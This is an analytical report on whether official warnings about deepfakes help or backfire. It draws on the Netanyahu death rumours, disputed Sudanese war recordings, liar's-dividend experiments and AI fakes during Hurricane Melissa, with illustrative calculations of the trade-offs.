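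Getting people to watch a warning is harder than paying for it. Suppose a government shows a YouTube advertisement once to each of its country's ten million people. If 18% watch for 30 seconds, as in the American study, the government gets 1.8 million views for $90,000, and the other 8.2 million people skip the warning. Paying to show it again will reach some of them, but people who skipped it once may skip it again.

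Advertisers can buy unskippable 20-second slots. In the EU survey, however, only one of the three 20-second videos significantly widened the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and harmless posts. A simple statement that the country will not surrender might lose less of its effect when shortened than a lesson on decontextualisation would, but nobody has tested this.

Monthly repeats for a year would cost the imaginary country only about $1.1 million if 1.8 million people watched every time. It is less clear whether monthly repeats would be enough, because Maertens and colleagues tested a single booster, after eight or nine days, and then followed people for only about three more weeks. A cautious government that expected an attack might repeat the message every week or two, changing the wording each time so that people kept paying attention.

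Time could limit governments more than money or attention does. The EU campaign ran for five weeks, after its organisers had interviewed experts, hired an agency and made videos in 27 languages. Ukraine's government published its 2022 warning as a few paragraphs of text. A government could make a general video in advance, but when it learns of a particular fake, a short statement on every channel it controls will usually be quicker than an advertising campaign.

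A warning also doesn't need to reach everyone equally. A fake order to surrender does the most damage if soldiers obey it, and commanders can brief their soldiers directly, repeat the message at every roll call and check that they have understood it. Advertising is more useful for reaching families, who may see the video first and phone someone at the front.

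## Real videos taken for fakes in Israel and Sudan

In March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released several genuine videos of himself to end rumours that he was dead, and many people online called them deepfakes. In Sudan, supporters of the army had been dismissing genuine recordings of an enemy commander in the same way since 2023. Both cases are awkward for warning campaigns, because a government can simply tell people that a particular video will be fake but has no equally simple message for people who doubt a real one.

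### From an extra finger to a death

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and rumours about Netanyahu soon followed. The first ones did not involve AI. *Fact check* (Klingberg, 2026) describes a TikTok video, viewed over two million times, that claimed he had fled to Germany and cited the landing of his government's plane in Berlin as evidence. A German official said the plane had come for its own safety, with only the crew aboard.

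*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) follows the death rumour from 9 March, when users shared footage of a burning house as proof that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. Users also noticed that two American envoys had cancelled a trip to Israel and that Netanyahu had missed a meeting on 11 March. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was called out of a television interview to see President Donald Trump, one user posted the clip with the words "Netanyahu is dead" and drew 8.3 million views. Another video showed a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on rubble. Two workers in it merged and a third vanished, so it was probably AI-made. Looking for visual flaws was useful in that case.

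On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, taking questions by video link. In a blurred still from it, his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Social media users concluded that AI had generated the video and that he must be dead. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, checked the full recording and found five fingers on each hand. The apparent sixth finger was probably light falling on his palm.

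Counting fingers became a popular test because older image generators often drew hands badly, and Geissler and colleagues' tips had included merged fingers. By 2026 the test had lost much of its value. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Ward in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that AI tools no longer produced the old glitches. A real hand could look as odd as before in a poor-quality still.

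The next day, X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about the image. Its reply, quoted in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), called the finger "a classic AI artifact" and said searches had found no matching video from any mainstream outlet. But Israel's Government Press Office had posted the whole press conference on YouTube, and several news organisations had reported on it. That same day, an account called "The Kremlin" posted a fabricated statement, attributed to Netanyahu's office, saying officials were trying to "establish contact" with him.

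### A café visit that outsiders could check

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem. When an aide asked about the rumours, he said he was crazy about coffee, a pun on the Hebrew word for "dead", which in slang can also mean "crazy about". He also held up both hands to show five fingers on each.

This video was unusually easy to verify. Reuters matched the room with older pictures of the café and worked out the date from several photos and videos that the café had posted that day (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*). The café wrote on Instagram that it had been "very happy to host" Netanyahu, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves with a designer's video from September 2025. For NDTV's *Ground Report*, a reporter went to the café two days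 after Netanyahu's visit.

Forensic analysts broadly agreed that the video was real. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University in the United States got mixed results, but they read the date on the café's till as 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had. Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, sent the clip to the human rights group Witness, which passed it to three teams of experts. All three judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts put this down to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

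The ordinary reporting is better evidence than the software, which can miss a new kind of fake or flag a real video as fake. Netanyahu's office would have needed the café's cooperation to fake the visit as well as the video.

Many users remained unconvinced. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* lists their objections, including that the coffee level never fell, the leaf in the foam survived a large sip, and the shelves were at an odd angle. "Don't let the fingers distract you from the coffee," one wrote. Grok said it was "100% sure" the clip was a deepfake, partly because a prime minister would not discuss covert operations in a café. It later acknowledged that he had visited a real café.

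Netanyahu tried again on 16 March with a video of himself chatting to people outdoors. Viewers noticed that a ring seemed to disappear from his finger, probably because of compression or a dropped frame. X users cited the ring and called the footage fake in a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. On 17 March he posted a fourth video, in which he told the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, that he was alive, and again held up his hands.

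A monitoring tool that Tuquero used counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That total would include repeated posts and posts denying the rumour, so it does not show how many people believed it. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That may be true of the users he describes, but nobody seems to have surveyed the wider public, and people reassured by the café video had little reason to post about it.

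### Why more videos did not end the doubt

Each new video gave doubters more material to search. Suppose that compression or bad light makes one frame in 1,000 of a real video look suspicious. If n is the number of frames, the probability that at least one looks suspicious is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A one-minute video with 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, so the probability of at least one glitch is 78%. For three such videos it is 99%, and for a half-hour press conference it is practically 100%. These figures are invented, and glitches in neighbouring frames are not independent. Still, the longer a leader speaks on camera, the more likely somebody is to find something odd.

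A person on X who mistakes a real image for a fake can post the suspicious frame and persuade millions of people who would never have noticed it. The false-alarm rates in experiments such as Geissler and colleagues' include only the first person's error, because participants judged the images on their own.

The videos also came from the office that doubters suspected of hiding his death. Let p be the probability that a viewer gives to Netanyahu's being dead, d the chance that his office would release such a video if he were dead, and a the chance that it would if he were alive. After seeing the video, the viewer should put the probability that he is dead at

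pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

A viewer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that he is dead. If the viewer thinks the office would release a convincing video 95% of the time if he were alive and 90% of the time if he were dead, seeing one lowers that estimate only to 49%. Evidence that the office would struggle to fabricate, such as foreign journalists meeting him in person, is far more useful. If the viewer would expect such evidence 95% of the time if he were alive but only 5% of the time if he were dead, the estimate falls to 5%.

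Such evidence was scarce. Lubell and Elwelly report that Netanyahu had visited bombed towns, a hospital and military bases since the war began, but that the media had little or no access and his office distributed the videos. Emergency rules also banned public gatherings. In peacetime, reporters would have seen him every day, and the rumour would have been hard to sustain.

Advice to check official channels doesn't solve this problem. A viewer who finds the café video on Netanyahu's own account learns that his office published it. That rules out an outside forger, but doubters were claiming that the office itself had faked the video. They could also point to a loose precedent. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that its researchers had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

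Doubters still had no good reason to ignore the café's photos. Tal Hagin, an analyst who teaches media literacy, told Chowdhury that people were starting from a conclusion and looking for evidence to fit it. When someone disproved one claim, he said, "they just move straight to the next so-called piece of evidence". Doubters who took six fingers as proof that the press conference was fake should have taken five fingers as at least slight evidence that the café video was real, but they cited the coffee as evidence of fakery instead.

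Grok and Community Notes then made these mistakes look independently confirmed. Sam Gregory of Witness said people turn to such tools because they seem neutral, so a wrong answer from one can create false confidence. A user who thought they saw six fingers and got the same answer from Grok might think two separate checks agreed, although the chatbot had only repeated the original error.

### Real fakes and official warnings

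Actual fakes were common in this war. One AI image of sunken American warships drew more than 100 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that over 5,000 Community Notes had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes had recently made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. These figures include notes that wrongly called real videos AI-made, and the search terms included general words such as "bot", so they don't measure the number of fakes.

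Before the press conference, Israeli agencies had warned the public about impersonators, but mostly about those using text messages and phone calls. On 2 March, National Insurance (2026), the benefits agency, warned of a fake message about wartime payments and listed its real channels. Haredim 10's *Funny* (2026) reported on 10 March that the National Cyber Directorate had followed with a campaign about frightening calls and texts. The directorate had received about 1,300 reports of such calls and texts, 77% of them about phishing, or attempts to steal personal information.

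All Israel News' *Israel cyber agency releases humorous video highlighting Iran's psychological warfare attempts* describes a satirical video that comes close to a classic inoculation. In the video, Iranian officials bring out their "doomsday weapon", a rotary telephone, and try to scare a man in Tel Aviv into surrendering. He knows their tactics and is unmoved. But the video doesn't teach viewers how to judge whether footage of their prime minister is real.

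The directorate has also warned about deepfakes. ThreatCluster's *New Phishing Scam Uses Deepfake Videos of Israeli Chief Rabbi* reports that the directorate alerted people to fake videos of Chief Rabbi David Yosef endorsing a medical product. ThreatCluster does not date the alert, so it may have come after the Netanyahu rumours.

No source connects any of these warnings with the doubts about Netanyahu. The rumours spread in Iran and in English-language posts, where Israeli agencies' advice reached few people, and they began before anyone counted his fingers. Years of general warnings could have made people quicker to suspect AI, as the Romney experiment by Ternovski and colleagues suggests, but nobody has measured that effect in this case. The finger test influenced the arguments people made, but it is not known whether they would have believed him without it.

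### Hemedti, dead or alive

For Sudan, unlike the Netanyahu episode, there is a survey of people who had seen a disputed video. Sudan's war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, controls the government, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, leads the RSF. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that Hemedti was dead and that AI had produced every new recording of him.

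The RSF released an audio message from Hemedti on 22 May 2023. *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023) presents two forensic analyses of it. Medex Forensics found patches of complete digital silence that suggested careful editing. DeepMedia ran the clip through detection software and judged it authentic with 98% confidence. But it warned that it had not trained the software on several voice generators, and that the analysis did not cover non-AI methods such as splicing old recordings together. The analyses therefore make an AI voice unlikely but do not establish that Hemedti was alive that day.

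Almost eight months into the war, Hemedti appeared on video touring Uganda, Ethiopia, Rwanda and other African countries. Geeska, a news site covering the region, writes that this instantly disproved the rumour, but some people dismissed the evidence even though foreign governments had received him. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes a prominent pro-army commentator who analysed Hemedti's voice and movements in an official appearance and concluded that the figure was an AI robot or a double who had undergone plastic surgery.

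*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) cites survey figures from Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation. Of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the news of his death, 52.6% believed it was real and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so the survey cannot establish that most such viewers believed the video.

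It also cannot show that nearly half of them thought the video was a deepfake. Those who were unsure may have suspected old footage, a double or a twin, which were all popular theories. Still, a genuine video of one of the two most important men in the war left a large share of these viewers unconvinced.

The army supporters' claim that Hemedti was dead worked much like Sweden's standing rule, except that it relied on a false statement of fact instead of a promise. Anyone who believed it had a reason to reject every later genuine recording of him, however convincing.

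### Two recordings and their comments

Mohamed also studied comments on X about two disputed audio recordings. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter, Jonny Gould, posted one of them, an AI-made recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* reports that it had 230,000 views and that well-known Sudanese politicians shared it.

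The other recording was genuine. In the summer of 2023, someone leaked a conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol mocked the army's leader and said he would accept any offer from the RSF. Ardol claimed that his opponents had used AI to fake it from online samples of his voice.

Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under each man's post, excluded those with profanity, and classified the rest by whether they trusted the post. She then recorded up to three reasons from each distrustful comment.

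| | Gould's post of the fake al-Burhan recording | Ardol's false denial of the real recording |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of reasons concerning AI | 10.3% | 35.2% |
| Share of reasons concerning the source's reputation | 37.0% | 16.4% |

High distrust had different consequences in the two cases. People who distrusted Gould's post were rejecting a misleading post, though not always the recording in it, while those who distrusted Ardol mostly accepted that the recording was real.

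Mohamed writes that 10.3% of the comments on the al-Burhan recording mentioned AI. But many comments gave several reasons for distrust, and her percentages for the different reasons add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the reasons recorded rather than shares of comments. The only total that fits the published figures is 146 reasons from 87 distrustful comments. By this calculation, 15 of the 87 comments, or 17%, mentioned AI.

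The 82.1% is also less reassuring than it seems, because another 24 of the distrustful comments accepted the recording as real and objected only to what Gould had written about it. One commenter defended al-Burhan for an order he had never given, arguing that the buildings he mentioned were near military sites, so it was better for the army to use them. Adding the ten comments that trusted the whole post brings the number that seem to have taken the fake for real to 34 of the 106, or about a third.

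Commenters on Ardol's denial paid more attention to the recording itself. Some pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. This was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it weakens as voice generators improve. Others told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. That argument is also weaker now, given the deepfakes of little-known Ukrainian lawmakers in 2026.

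Both posts made false claims, so someone who distrusted every post on X would have been right both times. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Sudanese users can tell real recordings from fake ones. A fairer test would include comments on a truthful post about a real recording.

Comments are also a poor measure of belief. Nobody asked these users whether they thought the recording was authentic, and a person who writes "We fully support our Sudanese military" may believe it, disbelieve it or not care. People who comment are likely to be more political than those who only read, and choosing the most-liked comments favours whatever opinion is popular among a post's readers. X's algorithm also influenced who saw each post. Mohamed acknowledges most of these limits, and her results are best read as a record of the reasons people gave in public.

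### Believing what one wants to believe

Mohamed's main explanation is motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. Someone who hates a commander may examine each frame of a video showing him alive but accept a rumour of his death without checking it. In the Beam Reports survey, 33.1% of 557 people said they felt happy at the news that Hemedti was dead. Mohamed suggests that some saw his death as a deserved punishment and others hoped it would end the war.

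The explanation is plausible, but Mohamed does not report whether the people who were happy at the news were also more likely to doubt the later video. The survey shows that many people had a motive to doubt it, but without that comparison it can't show whether the motive affected their judgement.

Some of the distrust could also have been reasonable. Prominent politicians had said Hemedti was dead, so even someone with no strong feelings about him had reason to be suspicious when he reappeared. Commenters who dismissed Gould's post because they distrusted Gould were roughly following the advice of media literacy courses to consider the source. They may have been biased in deciding whom to trust, but we can't tell from the comments alone.

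Researchers could separate the two explanations by paying people for correct answers. If payment brought supporters and opponents of Hemedti closer to agreement about a video, some of their earlier disagreement would have come from wishful thinking or a desire to show loyalty. If the gap stayed the same, it would be more likely that they sincerely disagree about who lies.

A prebunking lesson on how forgers work may help people who lack information. But someone looking for a reason to reject a video can apply the same lesson selectively, counting fingers in videos of enemies but not of friends. Gregory described claims that the Netanyahu videos were AI-generated as a kind of wish fulfilment, which applies both to people who want a fake to be real and to people who want a real video to be fake.

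### When crying "fake" helps a politician

Judging by the comments, Ardol gained little from his false claim. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022 to test when such claims do help. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story or video fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

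Both replies to written reports raised support for the politician compared with silence, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either reply. Even people from the other party became less hostile.

The replies mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of the four comparisons. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with deepfakes, since the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in this one. The experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger.

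Part of the difference between text and video may come from the wording of the politician's response. The politician only had to deny the written story, but had to claim that someone had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake when the evidence was a video, which is harder to accept.

The results on belief are less consistent. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of people who read no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who read one reply and 35% of those who read the other. Belief did not drop significantly in earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions. So a politician may gain support partly by convincing people that the scandal never happened and partly by looking combative.

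The failure of politicians' denials against video is reassuring, but it may not last. The experiments ended before anyone with a phone could generate a realistic video of a politician, and people who know this is now possible may find "that's a deepfake" easier to believe. Participants in the experiments also received no warning about deepfakes before the scandal. Researchers could add one to the same design to test whether it makes a guilty politician's denial more persuasive, which a government planning such a warning would want to know.

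Politicians in these experiments were denying evidence against themselves, but in the rumours about Netanyahu and Hemedti, other people denied evidence that the leaders wanted them to believe. A denial that works in one situation may not work in the other, because a politician caught on video has an obvious reason to lie, while a stranger who points out an odd finger may seem disinterested. Such a denial can have serious consequences. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped to spark a failed military coup.

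Governments use the tactic too. NewsGuard research cited by Fortune found that Iranian state media had labelled real footage of the 2026 war as fake, sometimes replacing it with doctored images. During the earlier fighting of June 2025, many people online dismissed an authentic video of a strike on a busy Tehran street as AI-generated propaganda, according to *The First AI War*, an analysis by the Iranian fact-checking organisation Factnameh.

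### When the government is a party to the dispute

A government that warns about deepfakes asks people to trust it about what is real, but Sudan's government is one side in a civil war. If it warned that videos of Hemedti might be fake, its supporters would have an official reason to reject genuine ones, and RSF supporters would probably ignore the warning. Both groups could end up less well informed.

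The army's side has also spread fakes. In March 2024 Obai Alsadig made a recording in which RSF commanders and civilian politicians seemed to plot a coup. He told African Arguments that it was satire, meant to show people how easy such fakes were to make. Journalists and national television shared it as genuine, though the broadcaster later removed it. The recording was in effect an inoculation, but it became disinformation once people shared it without the explanation. A government that wants to show people a sample deepfake should therefore build a label into the picture and sound, where it is hard to remove.

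The Thomson Foundation's *Information Manipulation in Sudan* reports that both sides in the war use networks of accounts to mislead people. Sudan Tribune reported that a woman named Suha stayed at home in Wad Madani with her three brothers because pro-army platforms were celebrating a decisive victory there on 18 December 2023. By the next morning, the army had withdrawn and the city had fallen. She would have good reason to doubt the army's next announcement, even a genuine order to evacuate.

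Sudanese law adds to the problem by criminalising online disinformation intended to "diminish the prestige of the state", among other things. Penalties include four years in prison and flogging. When officials who can use such a law call a recording fake, people may reasonably wonder whether it is actually forged or just embarrassing to the state.

An official warning could still help on a narrow subject, such as messages in the government's own name. The army could tell its soldiers that no commander will issue orders through a voice recording on social media. Soldiers already depend on the army for their orders, and they could follow this rule without accepting the army's account of the war. The rule would also have protected them from acting on a fake recording of al-Burhan.

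For everyone else, the warning would have to come from someone both sides might believe. Mohamed recommends more support for independent fact-checkers, along with radio and community outreach for people who are offline, and a WhatsApp service where users can forward suspicious messages. She also recommends prebunking, but cautions that it could make people more sceptical of genuine recordings. Fact-checkers also face accusations of bias, so some people would distrust them despite their independence.

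Another approach is to prepare evidence rather than warn the public. Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have authentic footage verified in advance because they expect someone to call it AI-generated. Similarly, before a war, a government could agree with news agencies from several countries that their reporters would regularly see its leader in person and keep their own recordings. Security might limit how often they met, and committed doubters could still accuse the agencies of taking part in the deception. But people who were unsure would have better evidence than another video from the leader's office.

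## Disaster warnings: AI videos during Hurricane Melissa, 2025

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. AI-made videos of floods, rescues and sharks had already spread on social media, and ministers were urging people to follow official channels. Sweden can tell its citizens to reject every report of surrender because it never intends to issue one. Jamaica's government could not give a similar blanket warning about storm reports, because it was about to send real forecasts and evacuation orders that people needed to act on at once.

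### Sharks, street parties and a false power cut

The day before landfall, the news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos, most with the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. AFP's *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* (2025) describes videos of invented newscasts, severe flooding and a woman crying for help while holding babies in a roofless house. Others showed people with strong Jamaican accents partying, boating and jet skiing. These were probably more dangerous to people in the storm's path because they made it look safe to stay put.

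In *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, Chan and Sobhan (2025) describe a clip of four sharks in a hotel pool and another of Kingston's airport in ruins. Henry Ajder, an AI expert, told them that most of the fakes he had seen were made to attract clicks, and that a video with millions of views could earn its creator a few thousand dollars. A government can't deter these creators by exposing a secret plan, as the United States hoped to do with Russia, because they aren't following a single plan.

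Much of the misleading footage was simply old. On the day of landfall, TikTok's top result for the storm was a compilation with more than 1.3 million views, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*. Most of its clips had already appeared in videos about other storms.

Some viewers also overlooked clear labels. One Sora video showed an old man refusing to "move for a little breeze", and a commenter prayed for "grandpa's home and mango tree". People commenting on another video, which had a Sora logo and an AI hashtag, asked whether anyone had helped a man swept away by the flood. The comments don't show how common such mistakes were. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, so advice to look for its logo is out of date.

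The AI videos that reporters described did not impersonate Jamaican officials, and the false messages that most resembled official instructions were rumours that needed no AI. On 25 October the power company, JPS (2025), denied a rumour that it would switch off the electricity at 1:30 that afternoon. Two days later the local government minister, Desmond McKenzie, denied that emergency shelters charged a fee (Our Today, *Shelters are free and available to all*, 2025). A poor family that believed the rumour about fees might have stayed in an unsafe house, while believing the AI videos of sharks would have done them little harm.

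### What officials said before and after the fakes

Prime Minister Andrew Holness warned about false information four days before landfall. In *Special Press Briefing on Preparedness for Tropical Storm Melissa*, Holness (2025) said that people might mislead the public out of malice, mischief or fun. He asked Jamaicans to follow the weather service, his office, his own pages, the Jamaica Information Service and the Ministry of Education and Information. He did not mention AI.

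At the same briefing, the environment minister, Matthew Samuda, said false forecasts were already circulating. His list of reliable sources included his own ministry and the national disaster agency, ODPEM, according to Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Minister Samuda Cautions Against Tropical Storm Misinformation* (2025). Two years earlier, ODPEM had also told people to rely on the authorities, according to Jamaica Observer's *Citizens advised to rely on authorities for information during emergencies* (2023).

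On 27 October, the information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said she was seeing the videos in her many WhatsApp groups and that many were fake. "And so we urge you to please listen to the official channels," she added. This was a correction for people who had already watched the videos, but it could still warn everyone else. According to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*, one AI-made aerial view had been on TikTok since at least 26 October, with a caption admitting that it was not real.

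The government's clearest prebunking came after the storm and concerned fake donation websites. *News from the OPM* (2025), published by Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister, dates the warning to 31 October. The country's cyber response team had found the sites while fraudsters were still building them. Caribbean National Weekly's *Government Warns of Fake Hurricane Relief Scams and Websites Targeting Donors* reports that minister Andrew Wheatley named some of the fake sites, gave the address of the only real one and explained that official addresses end in .gov.jm.

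That test works however convincing a fake site looks, but people have to apply it carefully because a fake address can contain the right letters in the wrong place, as supportjamaicagovjm.net did. CARICOM IMPACS's *Hurricane Melissa cyber security threats* (2025), an advisory from the Caribbean Community's security agency, reports that investigators had identified more than 28 fake domains by 17 November. The agency does not say how many donors the fraudsters deceived, so the count cannot show whether the warning worked.

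Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these messages changed what Jamaicans believed or did. TikTok seems to have removed more than two dozen videos after AFP reported them, but the removals don't show what people believed. The only sign that people doubted real footage is an anecdote in The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*, which reports that people seemed to question a genuine video from the Hurricane Hunters, the US Air Force crews who fly into storms. The fakes could have caused that doubt without any official warning.

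### Rescue pleas after the Kumamoto earthquake

Later disasters provide more examples of fakes but no better test of warnings. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto in Japan on 28 July 2026. *"외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* (설, 2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, describes a post on X from someone who claimed to be buried alive. The post had over 300,000 views, but the address it gave did not exist. An AI-made fake television news report about an explosion at a shopping centre drew tens of thousands of views on YouTube.

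When rescue pleas may be fake, officials, rather than the public, have to decide what to believe. Rescuers who trust every plea will waste time, as happened after the 2024 Noto earthquake, but if they become too suspicious, they may leave a real person under the rubble. They can reduce both errors by checking that the address exists and calling the sender back.

Kimura, in the opinion article *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users*, writes that people increasingly question genuine disaster footage too, and urges governments to adopt prebunking. The article gives no figures. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Präfekturen schließen sich im Kampf gegen Falschmeldungen nach Katastrophen zusammen* that Japanese prefectural governments agreed in September to work together against false reports after disasters. Such preparation matters more for earthquakes than for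 hurricanes, because officials don't have days to warn people before an earthquake.

The Philippine police chief warned of typhoon deepfakes in November 2025, but they were already online, according to Daily Tribune's *Fake Super Typhoon Uwan videos, photos circulating online, says PNP* (2025). Similarly, Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) calls itself a "prebunk" of AI-made weather alerts, although the outlet's fact-checkers had already found several. Such messages correct existing fakes and warn people about similar ones to come.

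Prebunking works best when forgers repeat themselves. Eurovision News Spotlight traces the hoax of sharks in flooded streets back at least 14 years, so an agency could confidently predict its return before the next hurricane. The agency could not predict as confidently which town a forged evacuation order would name.

### False alarms and lost trust

In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026), emergency management professor Amber Silver explains that people in a disaster urgently need facts but have few reliable ones. A warning about fakes gives them another reason to wait. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that people who know about deepfakes may hesitate when a genuine warning arrives, and that this hesitation leads to deaths. The argument is plausible,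 but the size of the effect is unknown.

The closest research is on false alarms, meaning official warnings of a danger that never arrives. Holness worried about them at his briefing because the storm was moving at only two miles an hour. He feared that if he acted too early, people would decide it wasn't coming and return to normal just before it hit. He had suspended schools the day before, five days ahead of landfall. He also told Jamaicans they had nothing to lose by preparing for a storm that never came, although he had just said that closing businesses too early would hurt the economy.

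*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), which surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found little sign that earlier false alarms had put people off evacuating. One possible explanation for the difference is that people have days to consult other sources before a hurricane but may have only minutes before a tornado.

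Neither study tested warnings about deepfakes. A false alarm may make people question whether the forecasters are right, whereas a deepfake warning may make them question whether the forecasters sent the message at all. An agency can settle that second doubt more easily if people know where to look. Ignoring fakes could also damage trust, because a family that flees after a forged evacuation order may blame the agency and stay at home next time.

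### When a general warning does more harm than good

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people each see 20 urgent messages during a disaster, of which 19 are real and one is fake. Without a warning, people reject the fake 50% of the time and each real message 5% of the time. A general warning about deepfakes raises these figures to 70% and 10%.

The warning reduces the number of people who believe the fake from 500 to 300, but it raises the number of real messages people reject from 950 to 1,900 out of 19,000. That is 200 fewer deceptions and 950 more rejected real messages, so the warning reduces total harm only if believing the fake does more than 4.75 times (950 / 200) as much harm as ignoring a real message.

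The warning does badly, even though discernment has improved, because real messages are much more common than fake ones. If it raised rejection of real and fake messages by the same amount, roughly as Ternovski and colleagues found with their videos, it would do more good than harm only if believing a fake were more than 19 times as harmful as ignoring a real message. If four of the 20 messages were fake and the original rates applied, believing a fake would only have to be more harmful than ignoring a real message.

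The harm from misjudging a message depends on what it tells people to do. Someone who obeys a forged evacuation order may lose a night's sleep and some money, but someone who ignores a real one may drown. A general warning about fakes could make people doubt real evacuation orders too, so it is a poor defence against forged ones unless they send people into danger. Believing a forged all-clear could be fatal, whereas doubting a real one usually just keeps people in the shelter too long. Officials could therefore ask people to be especially careful with messages that say the danger has passed.

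The example probably exaggerates the harm in one respect. Agencies repeat important orders, and police or neighbours may knock on the door, so someone who ignores one message may obey the next. Missing a weather update also matters much less than missing an evacuation order.

### Telling people where to check

Officials can tell people where to confirm a message instead of asking them to be suspicious. Suppose half of the 1,000 people check every message on an official channel, and the other half behave as if they had received no advice. Suppose also that the channel is always right when people can reach it. The table compares the results, again with invented numbers.

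| Advice | People deceived by the fake | Real messages ignored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 950 |
| General warning | 300 | 1,900 |
| Check, and the channel always answers | 250 | 475 |
| Check, but 20% of checks fail and people then ignore the message | 250 | 2,375 |
| Check, but 20% of checks fail and people then act on the message | 350 | 475 |

A working channel reduces both errors, which a general warning cannot do. But if people ignore whatever they can't confirm, they will miss more real messages unless the channel answers at least 95% of checks. Officials should also tell people what to do when they can't confirm a message. The safer instruction is usually to leave if the message is an evacuation order and to stay put if it is an all-clear.

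In a major disaster, some people will probably be unable to check whether a video is real. Melissa left 77% of Jamaica without power and badly damaged communications, according to Catalyst McGill's *The Impact of AI-Generated Content on Natural Disaster Response*. Most of the sources ministers had recommended were websites or social media pages. ODPEM also published telephone numbers for its national centre and each parish (Jamaica Observer, 2025), but thousands of simultaneous calls could overwhelm the lines. A battery-powered radio is more dependable because any number of people can listen at once.

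Ministers also gave people too many sources to check. Holness and Samuda gave different lists at the same briefing, though Holness said that the government coordinated all its pages centrally. If one page is slow to post an evacuation order, someone who checks only that page may conclude that the order is fake. BCI's *The Rise of False Information* (2026), written for business continuity professionals after the Kumamoto earthquake, recommends a single authoritative source, such as a crisis webpage. Sweden similarly directs people to the radio channel P4.

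People also have to go to the channel themselves instead of trusting a logo. Hạo Thiên reports in *When natural disasters are covered by fake information created by AI* that some fake storm videos in Vietnam carry the logos of weather agencies. In the Philippines, the state weather bureau had to disown a fake "emergency heat alert" that predicted up to 55 degrees, according to VERA Files' *Graphic on emergency heat alert from April 19 to May 31 fake*. A reader who knew the bureau's address could have checked its bulletin, which gave a maximum of 41 degrees for most of the country.

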